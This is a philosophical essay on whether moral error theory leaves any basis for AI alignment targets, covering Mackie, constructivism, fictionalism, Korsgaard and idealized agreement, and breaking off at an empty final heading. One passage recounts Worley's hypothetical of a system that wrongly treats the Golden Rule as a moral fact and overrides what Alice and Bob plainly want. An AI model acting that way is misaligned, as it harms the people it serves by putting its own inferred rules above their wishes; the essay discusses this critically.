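# Constructivism, Fictionalism and Idealized Agreement as Foundations for AI Values if Moral Error Theory Is True

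## Moral error theory and the choice of an alignment target

Metaethics is the study of what morality is, rather than of which acts are right. Its questions include whether there are moral facts and what people are doing when they call an act wrong. Moral error theorists hold that moral judgments imply an authority that nothing has, so none of them is true. On this view, someone who says that stealing is wrong is trying to state a fact, but there is no such fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist with an atheist, who thinks that believers make sincere claims about the world but that the gods who would make those claims true do not exist.

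Error theory matters for AI because companies train AI systems to behave well, and someone has to decide what that means. An *alignment target* is the set of values or standards that developers intend a system's behavior to meet. A developer asked to explain why a system should be honest will probably say that lying is usually wrong. Error theory implies that this answer is untrue, so if the theory is correct, the developer needs another account of what the training is for.

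A user might ask an AI assistant to write a job reference for a friend who has been struggling to find work, and to say in it, falsely, that the friend once supervised a team of five. The assistant can write the letter as asked, write it without the false claim, or refuse. Developers have to decide which of these responses training should favor, but if no moral claim is true, none of them is the morally right one.

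### Mackie's argument

The term "error theory" comes from the philosopher John Mackie, whose *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the thesis that there are no objective values. The usual reconstruction of his argument has a conceptual step, about what people commit themselves to when they make moral judgments, and an ontological step, about whether the world contains any such thing. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out the version for moral obligations, which runs roughly like this:

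1. Part of what "moral obligation" means is something objectively prescriptive.
2. So any moral obligation there is must be objectively prescriptive.
3. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
4. So there are no moral obligations.

Some readers take "objectively prescriptive" to mean that anyone who recognizes a moral demand feels moved to obey it, while others take it to mean that the demand gives people a reason to obey whether or not they feel moved. The second reading is the more plausible account of ordinary moral talk, and it is the one that creates a problem for developers.

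The encyclopedia's companion page, *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, explains this authority by distinguishing hypothetical from categorical imperatives. "Go to bed now" is usually hypothetical, because the speaker should withdraw it if the listener doesn't want a decent night's sleep. "Don't murder children" is categorical, because it applies even to a murderer who enjoys killing. Similarly, a friend might advise the user to leave out the false claim if she wants the employer to trust her in future, and that advice no longer applies if she doesn't care about the employer's trust. But the judgment that she should leave it out because lying is wrong is supposed to apply even if she doesn't care.

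Mackie accepts some categorical imperatives. Under the rules of chess, a player must move a bishop diagonally regardless of what she would like to do with it, and under the practice of promising, people must keep their word. Such requirements hold within an institution that human thought and behavior sustain, and logic does not require anyone to join. Mackie rejects the further claim that some requirements bind people independently of any institution, as part of the nature of things.

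One of Mackie's arguments that there are no such requirements starts from disagreement. Moral views vary a great deal, and disputes about them tend not to end. Mackie's example is monogamy. He thinks it more likely that monogamy took hold in one culture and not in another for historical reasons, and that moral approval followed the practice, than that one culture perceived moral facts about marriage that the other missed. Opponents reply that the variation is shallower than it looks, or that something other than error theory explains it better. The argument probably can't establish that conclusion on its own, since people have also disagreed for centuries over questions that did have answers.

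Mackie's case depends more on his argument from queerness. He argues that if moral demands were part of the fabric of the universe, they would be unlike anything else in it, and people would need a special faculty to detect them. The point about the faculty adds little, because it only arises if the demands are already strange. Mackie's examples are Plato's Form of the Good, which draws anyone who comprehends it toward good things, and the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke's view that a situation could by its nature call for a particular action. In *Moral Error Theory*, Olson (2014) distinguishes four queerness arguments, about how moral facts supervene on other facts, how anyone could know them, how they motivate, and how a fact could favor an action in a way that no non-normative fact explains. Olson finds only the last compelling.

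Critics can reject either step of the argument. Some agree that free-standing demands would be bizarre but deny that moral talk involves them. Kalf's *Moral Error Theory* (2013) replies that the commitment to such demands is non-negotiable, so people who dropped it would no longer be talking about morality. Other critics accept the commitment but see nothing bizarre in it. The dispute over what moral talk involves tends to stall because philosophers have no agreed test for which beliefs are part of a concept. David Lewis thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, but that a looser speaker could still apply the word "value" to something that deserves it imperfectly. He thought the choice between the two ways of speaking was "mainly a matter of temperament". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that there may be no fact about which side is correct. If so, AI developers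 would be unwise to wait for philosophers to settle the matter before training a system.

It is doubtful that Mackie held the theory now attributed to him. Berker counts forty-six places where he says that there are no *objective* values and none where he says that there are no moral values. On Berker's reading, Mackie thinks that moral values exist and depend on human concerns. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, reads him similarly, as wanting to drop the uses of moral words that contain the error and keep the rest. The label now refers to the stronger view that no moral judgment is true, and the question about AI values concerns that view. But after his first chapter, Mackie took on a task close to the one a developer faces. He thought that people make morality rather than discover it, and he argued for particular rules of conduct without appealing to objective values.

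Error theory is easy to confuse with two other positions. One is the view that everything is permitted. An error theorist denies that lying in a reference is morally wrong, but also denies that it is morally permissible, because permissibility would be a moral property too. The other is the view that human wishes can take the place of moral facts. *reminder morality is unsolved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes alignment researchers' tendency to assume their own favored metaethics. One example it gives is the argument that moral anti-realism is true, so people can't be wrong about their own values, and straightforwardly empowering humans is therefore a fine target. Error theory doesn't support this argument. The user may be badly wrong about whether a false reference will help her friend keep the job. Even if she knows her own aims perfectly, error theory doesn't explain why an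 assistant should serve them rather than the employer's.

### How far the error reaches

What moral error theory implies for developers depends on which reasons error theorists reject. Rowland (2020), in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, defines the target of the usual theory as *irreducibly normative* reasons, meaning reasons that no facts about desires, roles or conventions can account for. If I see a child drowning in a pond, I seem to have a reason to jump in even if I don't want to and my society doesn't require it. Error theorists of the usual kind deny that there are reasons like this, but they don't deny hypothetical reasons, which someone has only because of an aim they already hold. For example, my reason to go for a beer after work is just that going would satisfy a desire of mine. They also don't deny reasons of etiquette, which are just facts about what people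 in some society do and expect.

Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons*, calls theories that keep some reasons in this way modest and contrasts them with sweeping ones. Streumer (2017) defends a sweeping theory in *Unbelievable Errors*. He argues that all normative judgments are false, including judgments about what the evidence supports and which means people ought to take to their ends. Streumer concedes that nobody can believe this theory, because nobody can believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. He counts this in the theory's favor because it would explain why objections to the theory seem stronger than they are. Koons (2018), reviewing the book, replies that a possible explanation of an objection's appeal does not refute the objection without evidence that the explanation is correct. Chevarie-Cossette argues that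 we have no reason to believe the sweeping theory, because we know that we would have none if it were true.

If the sweeping theory is true, a developer has no reason to prefer one alignment target to another, or even to prefer training data that works to training data that doesn't. The modest theory still allows hypothetical reasons. For example, a company that wants employers to trust the letters its assistant writes has a hypothetical reason to train the assistant to leave out false claims. The question of what could stand in for moral truth therefore arises only on the modest theory.

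The modest theory may be hard to keep modest because of what philosophers call the companions in guilt argument. Evidence that dinosaurs once existed seems to give people a reason to believe that they did, regardless of what they want, and if such reasons are acceptable, it is hard to see what is so peculiar about moral ones. Rowland replies that the problem lies in *second-personal* reasons, which arise from someone's authority to demand something of someone else, as a promisee can demand that a promise be kept. Evidence gives nobody that kind of authority over what others believe, so one can reject irreducible second-personal reasons and keep reasons for belief.

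The answer may well work, but it narrows the theory. If Alice is standing on Beth's foot, Rowland's error theorist denies that Beth's authority to complain gives Alice a reason to move, but can still accept that the badness of pain gives her one. A developer who accepted this could aim at reducing pain and would not need a substitute for moral truth. The difficult case is the one in which the only reasons for action come from people's aims and conventions.

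### Targets, and how they reach a model

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats a system as aligned only relative to a specified target. It divides specifying that target into a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic problem (what people want and what effects actions will have) and a dynamic problem (what to do when the target changes). Error theory bears on the normative problem. A developer could know exactly what every user and employer wants and still have to decide whose wants count.

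Developers then have to state the target in a form that training can use, a step known as value specification. A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some outputs more likely. The training signal is the data or score that determines which outputs become more likely, and it commonly comes from one of the following sources.

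An AI can be trained on people's comparisons of its responses. A rater reads two responses to the job-reference request, such as a letter with the false claim and one without it, and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to predict what raters prefer. It then scores new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) outlines the method.

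Developers collect or write example documents that display the behavior they want, such as frank but kind letters of reference, and the model learns to produce similar text. They may also leave out texts they find unacceptable. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) lists this selection of texts among the usual proposals for making language models moral, alongside training on human moral judgments and imposing rules.

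Developers write down a principle, such as "do not help a user deceive a third party". A grader, often another model, scores how well each response complies with it. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

None of these methods uses moral facts. A rater's choice has the same effect on the reward model whether the rater was perceiving a moral truth, expressing a dislike or clicking at random. Error theory therefore doesn't change how training works, but it does remove one justification for training on these raters' choices, these documents or this principle. Lu makes the related point that what people now call AI ethics extends the ethics of AI's designers, who decide which values their products should follow.

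Unanimity among the raters would not restore that justification either. Mackie points out that universal agreement in valuing something would make the value intersubjective, not objective. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) asks researchers to separate describing people's norms from endorsing them as a target, and warns that a vaguely specified target can make socially contingent judgments look universal. If seven of ten raters prefer the honest letter, the developer has learned only what those ten raters prefer.

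If there are no objective values, it seems that even a very capable AI system could learn only more facts by investigating, and not which outcomes to prefer. Mackie made a similar point about people in reply to the philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare imagined one world with objective values built into it and another without them, where people care about the same things in both, and asked what the difference could be. Mackie answered that the worlds differ in how people can come to care about things. If something in the world validated certain concerns, a person could acquire those concerns just by finding something out. Otherwise, a new concern is a change in the person's feelings that no discovery could supply.

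Moral error theory matters most for alignment targets stated in moral terms. Such a target can be direct ("act with compassion") or indirect ("do whatever the true moral theory endorses"). *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) distinguishes these from psychological and procedural targets. Psychological targets include what users prefer, or would prefer if they had full information. Procedural targets include whatever wins a referendum. The kinds overlap, since a method for combining many people's preferences is both psychological and procedural.

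If error theory is true, the indirect moral target is empty, because there is no true moral theory to endorse anything. A direct moral target may still steer training, since a model can learn how people use the word "compassion", but the target is then psychological because it depends on how people use the word. Psychological and procedural targets remain well defined, but adopting them still requires a reason, which several philosophical traditions try to provide.

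Constructivists think that normative truths are whatever follows from a certain procedure or from the standpoint of a creature that values things. Kantian constructivists think that some norms follow from agency itself and so bind every agent, while Humean constructivists think that norms follow only from the particular values an agent already has. An idealization procedure makes a specified change to a person, such as giving her full information or removing her inconsistencies, and treats her resulting attitudes as the standard. In idealized agreement, the standard is what a group of people would accept under stated conditions, such as fairness or impartiality. Moral fictionalists think that moral talk is, or should become, a useful fiction that people accept without believing it. Fictionalism suits an error theorist well. Constructivism is less suitable because most constructivists believe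 in mind-dependent moral truths. An error theorist who uses their procedures therefore has to drop the claim that the procedures yield moral truth.

### What "arbitrary" can mean

The obvious objection to all of these substitutes is that they are arbitrary. Ridge raises it against Mackie's own project, arguing that if people are to remake morality, their reasons for doing it one way rather than another should be less arbitrary than a tyrant's wishes or a code among thieves. But calling the substitutes arbitrary can express several different objections.

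A choice is *groundless* if no one can give a reason for it from any standpoint. For example, a shopper who wants tomatoes and faces two identical tins has a reason to take one of them, but her choice of the left tin over the right is groundless.

A choice is *contingent* if the reasons for it hold only from a standpoint that could have been different. For example, a woman renews her season ticket at the football club where her grandfather used to take her. She knows she would support another club if she had grown up in another city, but her reasons are still good reasons for her.

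A result is *underdetermined* if a procedure, correctly followed, permits more than one answer. For example, if a school gives its essay prize to the pupil with the highest mark, and two pupils share the highest mark, the judges can name either without breaking the rule.

A developer's decision about the job reference can be arbitrary in each of these ways. A developer who flips a coin to decide between refusing and writing the corrected letter makes a groundless choice. One who trains the assistant to drop the false claim because the company cares about the people who read the letters makes a contingent choice, since a company that cared only about pleasing users could just as consistently train it to keep the claim. The principle "never write anything false" leaves the result underdetermined, because it rules out the letter as requested but permits both the corrected letter and the refusal.

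Underdetermination is a worse problem than contingency for an alignment target. On the modest error theory, reasons for action generally depend on aims or conventions that could have been different, unless Kantian constructivists are right that some aims come with being an agent. An error theorist can therefore hardly reject a target for being contingent. If a target is underdetermined, a further rule is needed to break the tie, and choosing that rule is arbitrary unless there is a reason for it. An arbitrary choice hardly matters between tins of tomatoes, but it matters more when one developer's coin flip determines how an assistant answers everyone who asks it for a reference.

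## What a designer can still aim at if no moral claim is true

"What should we align AI with?" looks like a moral question. If it is, error theory implies that every answer of the form "morally, you ought to align it with this" is untrue, and a developer who accepts the theory seems to have nothing left to work out.

The usual way around this is to read the "should" as relative to a person's goals. Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, distrusts claims that a person should do something regardless of their goals, but accepts claims that a person should do something given certain goals. To keep his conclusions general, he relies on goals that nearly everyone has, such as holding true beliefs and getting along with friends. A developer can likewise ask which alignment targets would serve or frustrate the goals people already have. That question has true and false answers,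 as it did for the company that wanted employers to trust its assistant's letters. But Lutz is advising a single person about her own goals, so a company that asks his question still has to decide whose goals count.

The restatement also assumes that there are hypothetical reasons. Jaquet (2020) points out in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* that the question doesn't arise for sweeping error theorists like Streumer, who reject those reasons too. Williams, in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism*, thinks that even they can accept claims about desires and the effective means to them, which he calls "recommendations". An example is the claim that employers will trust the letters only if the letters are accurate. For Streumer, this becomes a judgment about what to do only when someone adds that people ought to do what they want to do. Without that addition, it is an ordinary empirical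 claim, which the sweeping theory doesn't deny. Williams asks which policy is most recommendable rather than which one anybody ought to adopt.

A developer who accepts the sweeping theory can therefore know that she wants accurate letters and that certain training data would produce them, but she has no reason to use the data. Williams concedes that her choice is arbitrary if that means it is made without normative reasons, but he doubts that she will mind. It would be odd to see how to get what you want and then refuse to care about it until someone gave you a reason. This is surely right as a prediction about most people, but it is less helpful when two developers want different things. On the sweeping theory, neither has any reason to give way, and there is only the decision they make and the facts about its effects. On the modest theory, they can at least look for a further aim that they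 share.

### The "now what" problem

Lutz's "now what" problem is what error theorists should do with moral thought and talk once they conclude that it is all untrue. In his example, Errol has just finished a dissertation defending error theory when he finds his friend Rachel watching a news report about a serial killer. She says it's awful and asks whether he agrees. Developers face a version of Errol's difficulty, because users will ask an assistant whether cruelty is wrong and training has to favor some reply.

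Abolitionists would drop moral talk, much as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. They would train the assistant to say that cruelty causes pain and fear, and perhaps that the user would regret it, without ever calling it wrong. Lutz thinks that avoiding moral claims goes badly in conversation. If Errol says only "I hate serial killers", Rachel will notice what he is avoiding, and if he says that the killer did nothing wrong, he may lose a friend. An assistant that dodged the question would probably alarm people in the same way, and many users would hear "nothing is wrong" as permission. Still, abolitionists have a serious complaint about moral talk. Ian Hinckfuss, one of the view's main defenders, argued that it gives power to people who pass for morally superior and leaves everyone else feeling guilty and inferior. That matters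 when training a system that could end up moralizing to a very large number of people.

Conservationists would keep moral belief. Jonas Olson recommends believing moral claims in everyday life and attending to error theory only in detached settings such as a seminar room. An assistant trained on this plan would tell most users that cruelty is wrong, but tell a student of metaethics that no moral claim is true. Lutz objects that believing and disbelieving the same thing is irrational, and that calling this "compartmentalization" names the problem without solving it. Olson responds that people do this all the time. Someone who knows that a brilliant speaker is a liar may still believe him while listening. Lutz replies that this listener has just changed her mind, and will change it back when the speech is over.

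The charge of irrationality may not apply to an assistant, since it isn't clear what a language model believes, if anything. But a user who asks about cruelty and then about metaethics will get conflicting answers, and she can fairly ask which one the developer endorses.

Apart from fictionalism, the remaining answers replace moral judgments with something else. Lutz calls his version substitutionism, and it depends on a distinction between the parts of a concept that people can give up and the parts they can't. Perfect goodness is essential to the concept of God, for example, but having given Moses commandments may not be. Error theorists think that authority over people, whatever they want, is an essential part of the concept of wrongness, and that nothing has such authority. Lutz proposes dropping that part and using the old words for what is left, which he calls the "salvaged concept".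 In the version he prefers, when Errol tells Rachel that serial killing is wrong, he means that he disapproves of it. Rachel will misunderstand him, but Lutz considers this a small drawback because she mostly wants to know whether Errol shares her revulsion.

An assistant trained in this way would say "Yes, cruelty is wrong", but it is unclear whose disapproval it would be reporting. Errol can report his own. If the assistant has no attitudes, then its sentence is false on Lutz's translation, and the developer has replaced one false claim with another. The developer could decide that the sentence reports the company's disapproval, or most people's. Either reading would make it true, but on any question where the company and the public disagree, a moral sentence would be true on one reading and false on the other.

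Kalf proposes a replacement he calls revolutionary cognitivism, on which people would still have beliefs about right and wrong but would mean something weaker by them. He calls the weaker notion "schmoral." An action is schmorally wrong for someone if her own desires, together with the demand that she be consistent, count against it. Suppose a woman wants never to steal, but also wants a particular bike and knows that taking it would be stealing. She could become consistent by ceasing to want the bike, but she could do so equally well by giving up her general desire not to steal, and a person who simply wants to steal is making no mistake.

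On Kalf's account, the assistant could correctly tell most users that cruelty is wrong, because most people have desires that cruelty would frustrate. It would be mistaken if it said so to a user who enjoys cruelty and wants nothing that conflicts with it. Kalf expects such people to be rare, and he values the word "wrong" as a shorthand that saves everyone else a long calculation about their desires. But a developer would most want the answer to hold for the user who enjoys cruelty. Kalf thinks schmoral language could still work on such people, since speakers can use it to "bully" those whose basic desires differ from theirs, and he points out that on his theory this isn't morally wrong. A company that wants its users to trust the assistant still has a good hypothetical reason not to train it to bully them.

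Revolutionary expressivists, among them Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge, would have people use moral words to express attitudes instead of reporting them. Svoboda's *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* (2015) recommends a related view. The assistant might reply "Don't be cruel!", which is neither true nor false and so can't be in error. The standard objection, called the Frege-Geach problem, concerns moral reasoning. Somebody who says "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" isn't expressing disapproval of lying, so it is hard to explain how this sentence combines with "lying is wrong" to support a conclusion. The problem would matter to a developer who wants a model to extend a written principle to new cases. According to Jaquet, Svoboda's solution is that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes,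 namely disapproving of lying while not disapproving of getting your brother to lie. Critics say that this makes the combination odd but doesn't make the argument valid. The oddness may be enough for training, since a grader can mark down the combination without a theory of validity.

Jaquet argues that these replacements amount to abolitionism. If abolitionists coined the word "rong" for whatever Kalf or Lutz now means by "wrong", the two words would have the same meaning, and it would be silly to call only one of them moral because of its spelling. Prinzing, in *Metaethical Revisionism*, thinks that people could repair a moral concept and keep it, but he thereby rejects the error theorist's claim that the faulty part is essential to it.

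A developer can leave the classification to philosophers, but the choice of word matters. Jaquet says that thoughts, rather than words, motivate people. Williams answers that moral words motivate listeners who still believe in morality, and he cites studies in which a class on the ethics of eating meat reduced meat-eating and a moral appeal to credit card customers reduced late payment. If he is right, an assistant that says "wrong" in a replacement sense will influence people more than the new meaning warrants, because they will understand the word in its old sense.

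### Constructivism as a replacement for morality

Constructivists think designers don't need a replacement for moral truth, because some moral claims are true. In *Constructivism and the Error Theory*, Lillehammer describes constructivism and error theory as closely related, because both imply that people make morality rather than find it. Error theorists add that moral claims could be true only if morality were more than that, so they think none are. If the right procedure rules out cruelty, the constructivist concludes that "cruelty is wrong" is true, while the error theorist still thinks it untrue. Nobody can consistently hold both views, and Lillehammer slightly favors constructivism.

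An error theorist can still borrow the constructivist's procedure. Lillehammer calls this sort of option "revisionary moralism", which means reinterpreting moral claims so that they require only the kind of objectivity they can have. He finds a precedent in Mackie, who thought it legitimate to look for principles that fit our sense of justice, as long as nobody confuses this with discovering an objective truth.

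The replacement keeps a difference between correct and incorrect answers, but that difference matters little by itself. Lillehammer shows this with an invented word, "blip", which means anything that I convince you to despise on a Tuesday. There are now facts about blips, and people can be mistaken about them, but anyone may refuse to take an interest. Similarly, a company could stipulate that a "good" reply is one that at least seven of ten raters prefer. Some replies would then in fact be good, and a model could be wrong about which ones, but a user who learned the definition would be free not to care whether a reply met it.

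The replacement loses what Lillehammer calls inescapability, the authority that moral claims seem to have even over people who don't care about them. An error theorist who adopts a constructivist procedure can train an assistant to say "By the principles I follow, cruelty is wrong". If the user asks why he should care about those principles, the assistant can only point to things he already cares about.

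In an earlier paper, *Moral Error Theory* (2004), Lillehammer compares treating moral judgments as a fiction with a second option, which makes them relative to a framework of assumptions but doesn't claim that all reasonable people would converge on it. He thinks the second option suits an error theorist who starts out taking moral thought seriously. A company's written principles for its assistant could be such a framework. Unlike the rule about blips, these principles were presumably chosen for a purpose, such as users' safety, and a user who cares about the same thing has a reason to care about the principles.

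### Settling conflicts without moral facts

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives developers a reason not to rely on moral facts even if they are unsure whether error theory is true. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably turn out either very well or catastrophically. Rejecting an alignment scheme that would have worked causes some delay, but trusting one that fails could be catastrophic. He concludes that when developers must assume something they can't establish, they should choose the assumption least likely to make them trust a bad scheme.

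Worley then imagines a world with no moral facts, and a system whose designers assumed it would find some. The system comes to believe that the Golden Rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", is a moral fact. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie, so both could have what they want. But the system notices that Alice wants other people not to eat cake, and infers from the Golden Rule that she can't really want to eat it herself. It reasons the same way about Bob and pie, and both of them end up worse off.

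The opposite mistake, wrongly assuming that there are no moral facts, seems milder to Worley because the facts may still affect the system indirectly by influencing what people value. He recommends that designers assume neither that moral facts exist nor that they don't, so that the system can look for them without depending on them.

The cake example is a little unfair to realists, because the damage comes from a strange application of one rule. A system that was mistaken about a gentler principle might do no harm. Worley also counts the outcome as worse because Alice and Bob get less of what they want, and that judgment relies on a standard of its own. An error theorist can accept that standard for the same ordinary reason Alice and Bob would. Still, the argument shows that a false belief in a moral fact can lead a system to override what people plainly want, which is a good reason not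 to make a scheme depend on such facts existing.

But dropping the moral facts doesn't get rid of normative assumptions, as Worley himself says. Values conflict, both between people and within one person, and a system that acts on them needs a way to settle the conflicts. In another of his examples, Alice and Bob, who are now the only people in the world, both value fairness. The system adopts fairness as its norm because its programmers told it to adopt any value that everyone expresses. One day Alice wants pie and Bob wants cake. Fairness allows the system to let both of them eat both, or to let neither eat either, so it doesn't determine which the system should do.

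The outcome also depends on the programmers' rule. They could have told the system to follow the majority, or whoever cares most. With more than two people, there may be very little that everyone values. If error theory is true, no moral fact favors one of these rules over the others, so developers have to choose one. They can still defend their choice by its effects, for example by saying that people will put up with it.

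### Using AI to find moral facts

Some people hope that a sufficiently capable AI could find out what is right, so that developers would not have to make this choice. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare such a system to a microscope. A "moral microscope" would let people test hypotheses about right and wrong, much as a microscope lets doctors test a hypothesis about an infection. They see a difficulty even if there are moral facts. To check whether the machine was working, people would have to compare its answers with the values, principles and cases they already accept, and it is unclear when they should trust the machine over their own careful judgment.

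An antirealist would think it misguided to build an instrument for detecting moral facts, because there are none to detect. Frank and Klincewicz suggest that an antirealist can instead expect a machine to do what people do when they make moral judgments. They liken this to a weather model, which takes in conditions and predicts an outcome. Such a system could predict that most people will condemn a cruel act, and it could be right whether or not any moral claim is true.

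But a simulation also copies people's flaws. Frank and Klincewicz mention scope insensitivity, the tendency to become less willing to help each individual as the number in need rises. A realist can say that a machine without this tendency would be closer to the moral truth, but an error theorist can call it an improvement only for people who want their help to grow in proportion to the number in need. Someone therefore has to decide whether the system should copy the tendency or correct it, and a more accurate simulation wouldn't settle that.

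Perhaps the system could make such corrections itself. According to Lu, an AI would need three capacities to have an ethics of its own, namely moral reasoning, moral intentionality and moral reflection. A system reflects, in Lu's sense, when it examines its own moral framework and revises it after detecting inconsistencies. Lu doesn't count merely adjusting outputs in response to rewards as reflection, even when a military drone learns to spare medics this way.

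This definition doesn't require any moral claim to be true. A system can detect a conflict between two of its principles, just as an editor can detect a conflict between two chapters of a novel. An error theorist can therefore accept that an AI might reflect on its values, and might even have an ethics of its own in Lu's sense, while denying that any of its moral claims are true.

Reflection of this kind may not settle much, though. Suppose an assistant believes it should be frank and should help people in need, and a user asks it to put a false claim in a reference for her struggling friend. It could restore consistency by limiting either its frankness or its help. Both revisions satisfy Lu's definition, and if there are no moral facts, neither is the correct one.

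## Kantian constructivism: deriving norms from agency

If an assistant can restore consistency by limiting either its frankness or its helpfulness, it needs more than consistency to decide which to limit. Kantian constructivists think reflection can provide more, because every agent has some commitments just by being an agent. If they are right, a person who enjoys cruelty and wants nothing that conflicts with it has still overlooked commitments she has as an agent.

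A modest error theorist, who still accepts hypothetical reasons, could use such a commitment. If nobody could act without a certain aim, that aim would give everyone the same hypothetical reasons, and a developer could appeal to those reasons without mentioning moral facts.

### From reflection to humanity

The best-known derivation is Christine Korsgaard's, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from people's ability to step back from their desires. A user who wants to put a false claim in her friend's job reference can notice this desire and ask whether it is really a reason to include the claim. A dog can't ask this about its desire for a biscuit. Once the user has asked, she needs an answer before she can go on. For Korsgaard, calling a desire a reason means saying that it has survived this kind of scrutiny.

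Scrutiny needs a standard, and Korsgaard takes from Kant the idea that a free will must act on some law, which nothing outside the will can supply. The only requirement left is to act on a *maxim*, or principle of action, that one could will as a law. Kant called this requirement the *categorical imperative*. Korsgaard admits that it leaves a great deal open, because the law might cover only the desire of the moment, one person's interests over her whole life, or all rational beings. She calls only the last kind the moral law.

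A person chooses between them according to her *practical identity*, which Korsgaard defines as "a description under which you value yourself". Examples include being someone's friend, a nurse or a Christian. The user may feel that she has to help as a loyal friend, but that as an honest person she couldn't live with herself if she lied.

The rest of the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can step back from their desires, so they can't act on a desire without treating it as a reason.
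2. A person treats a desire as a reason only in light of some practical identity that she values.
3. So anyone who acts must value some practical identity.
4. She needs a practical identity because she is human, meaning a creature that reflects before it acts, and not because she is a friend or a nurse.
5. So anyone who acts must value her own humanity.
6. If her own humanity is a source of reasons for her, everyone else's humanity is a source of reasons for her too.
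7. So anyone who acts must value everyone's humanity.

Step 6 is the one critics usually reject, and Korsgaard agrees with them that consistency doesn't establish it. If my desires are reasons for me, consistency requires me to admit that yours are reasons for you, but not that yours are reasons for me. A chess player can see that her opponent has a reason to take her queen without having any reason to let him.

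Korsgaard tries to close the gap with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that there couldn't be a language that only its speaker could understand, because nothing would count as using its words wrongly. She thinks that reasons can't be private either. When people hear a language they know, they find it almost impossible to hear it as mere noise, and if I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you will probably picture one. In her view, I can get into your thoughts just by talking to you, and this is how other people can obligate us.

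This shows at most that other people must be able to *understand* my reasons. When the friend explains how badly she needs the job, the employer understands why she wants it, but he may still have no reason to hire her.

Some readers object earlier, at step 5, because they don't see why the source of all value must itself be valuable. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, now answers that she doesn't need that general claim. She argues that valuing a person normally means treating what that person cares about as important, so if you pursue your own interests just because they are yours, you already value yourself. That seems to describe most people, although Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street deny that any particular value follows from the mere fact that someone values things. But the new answer makes step 6 seem harder to defend, because plenty of people treat their own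 interests as important and other people's as unimportant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) discusses a Mafioso whose practical identity gives him obligations to his associates. On Korsgaard's view, he can't coherently justify his conduct, because his special loyalties have authority only if he also values humanity in general. Without step 6, he can consistently value his own humanity, be loyal to his family, and extort money from shopkeepers.

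### Acting as a unified self

Korsgaard later approached the problem by asking what makes something an action. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008) she contrasts two models of the mind. In the model she attributes to Hume, reason and passion struggle for control of the person. In the model she finds in Plato and Kant, a person is more like a city with a constitution, and something counts as her action only if it comes from her as a whole. A man whose arm hits someone during a seizure hasn't acted, because the movement came from a force at work in him.

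*Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) explains how Korsgaard gets from here to the categorical imperative. The standards for a house come from what houses are for, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad house, and a pile of bricks isn't a house at all. Action has standards of the same kind, because to act is to make *yourself* the *cause* of something. To be a cause, you have to take effective means to your ends. For the cause to be you, something over and above your impulses has to choose among them. Korsgaard thinks this would be missing if you acted on a reason that had no implications beyond one occasion, which she calls "particularistic willing". So you must will your maxim as a universal law.

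Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, doubts this step, and it seems possible to do something once, on a whim, and remain a unified agent. Korsgaard would probably say that someone who acts on a whim still follows a principle, that of treating the desire of the moment as a reason, but then the requirement to follow a principle is very easy to meet.

It is also a requirement about one person. A law that covers all the occasions of my own life would unify me, and it needn't mention anybody else. Korsgaard tries to bring other people in through shared action. If a teacher and a student are to agree on a time to meet, each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on the decision, or they aren't really deciding together. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, reconstructs the argument that follows:

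1. To interact with someone in this way, I must respect her humanity.
2. I must interact in this way with myself, because my present self has to cooperate with my later self.
3. I can't restrict these interactions to some chosen set of selves, because selves are formed by acting and so have no boundary before the choice.
4. So I must respect everyone's humanity.

Walden grants the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the third. He imagines homesteaders on a prairie with no property lines, each of whom has just started to build a house. If a neighbor proposes a joint project, a homesteader can sensibly reply that he would rather work on his own house, even though it hardly exists yet. Likewise, I can decide to keep my distance from Felix before it is settled exactly who I will become. Walden adds that lacking a sharp boundary doesn't make a category universal. No exact number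 of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but someone with a quarter of a million hairs is clearly not bald. These objections seem decisive to me as they stand, since Korsgaard needs the conclusion to cover everyone and the argument covers only a vaguely bounded group of people around each agent.

Successful wrongdoers are also a problem for this view. If moral principles are what unify an agent, a bad person should lack unity. Korsgaard accepts this and says that unity comes in degrees, so bad action is defective action, much as a leaking house is a defective house. Pauer-Studer replies that people often do wrong after careful strategic thought and may be very well unified. Korsgaard also suggests that a bad person gives herself the wrong law, such as a law of honor or prudence. But her case for morality was that a free will's own law just is the categorical imperative, so a free will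 could not give itself a wrong one.

Pauer-Studer would keep the categorical imperative as a rule that constitutes the practice of morality, rather than agency. Someone who rejects it outright loses her standing as a moral agent, much as someone who keeps moving her pawns sideways is no longer playing chess. An error theorist can accept this, because Mackie did not object to requirements that hold inside a human institution. But because the rule holds only inside the practice, it gives someone who doesn't want to take part no reason to follow it.

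### "Why should I be an agent?"

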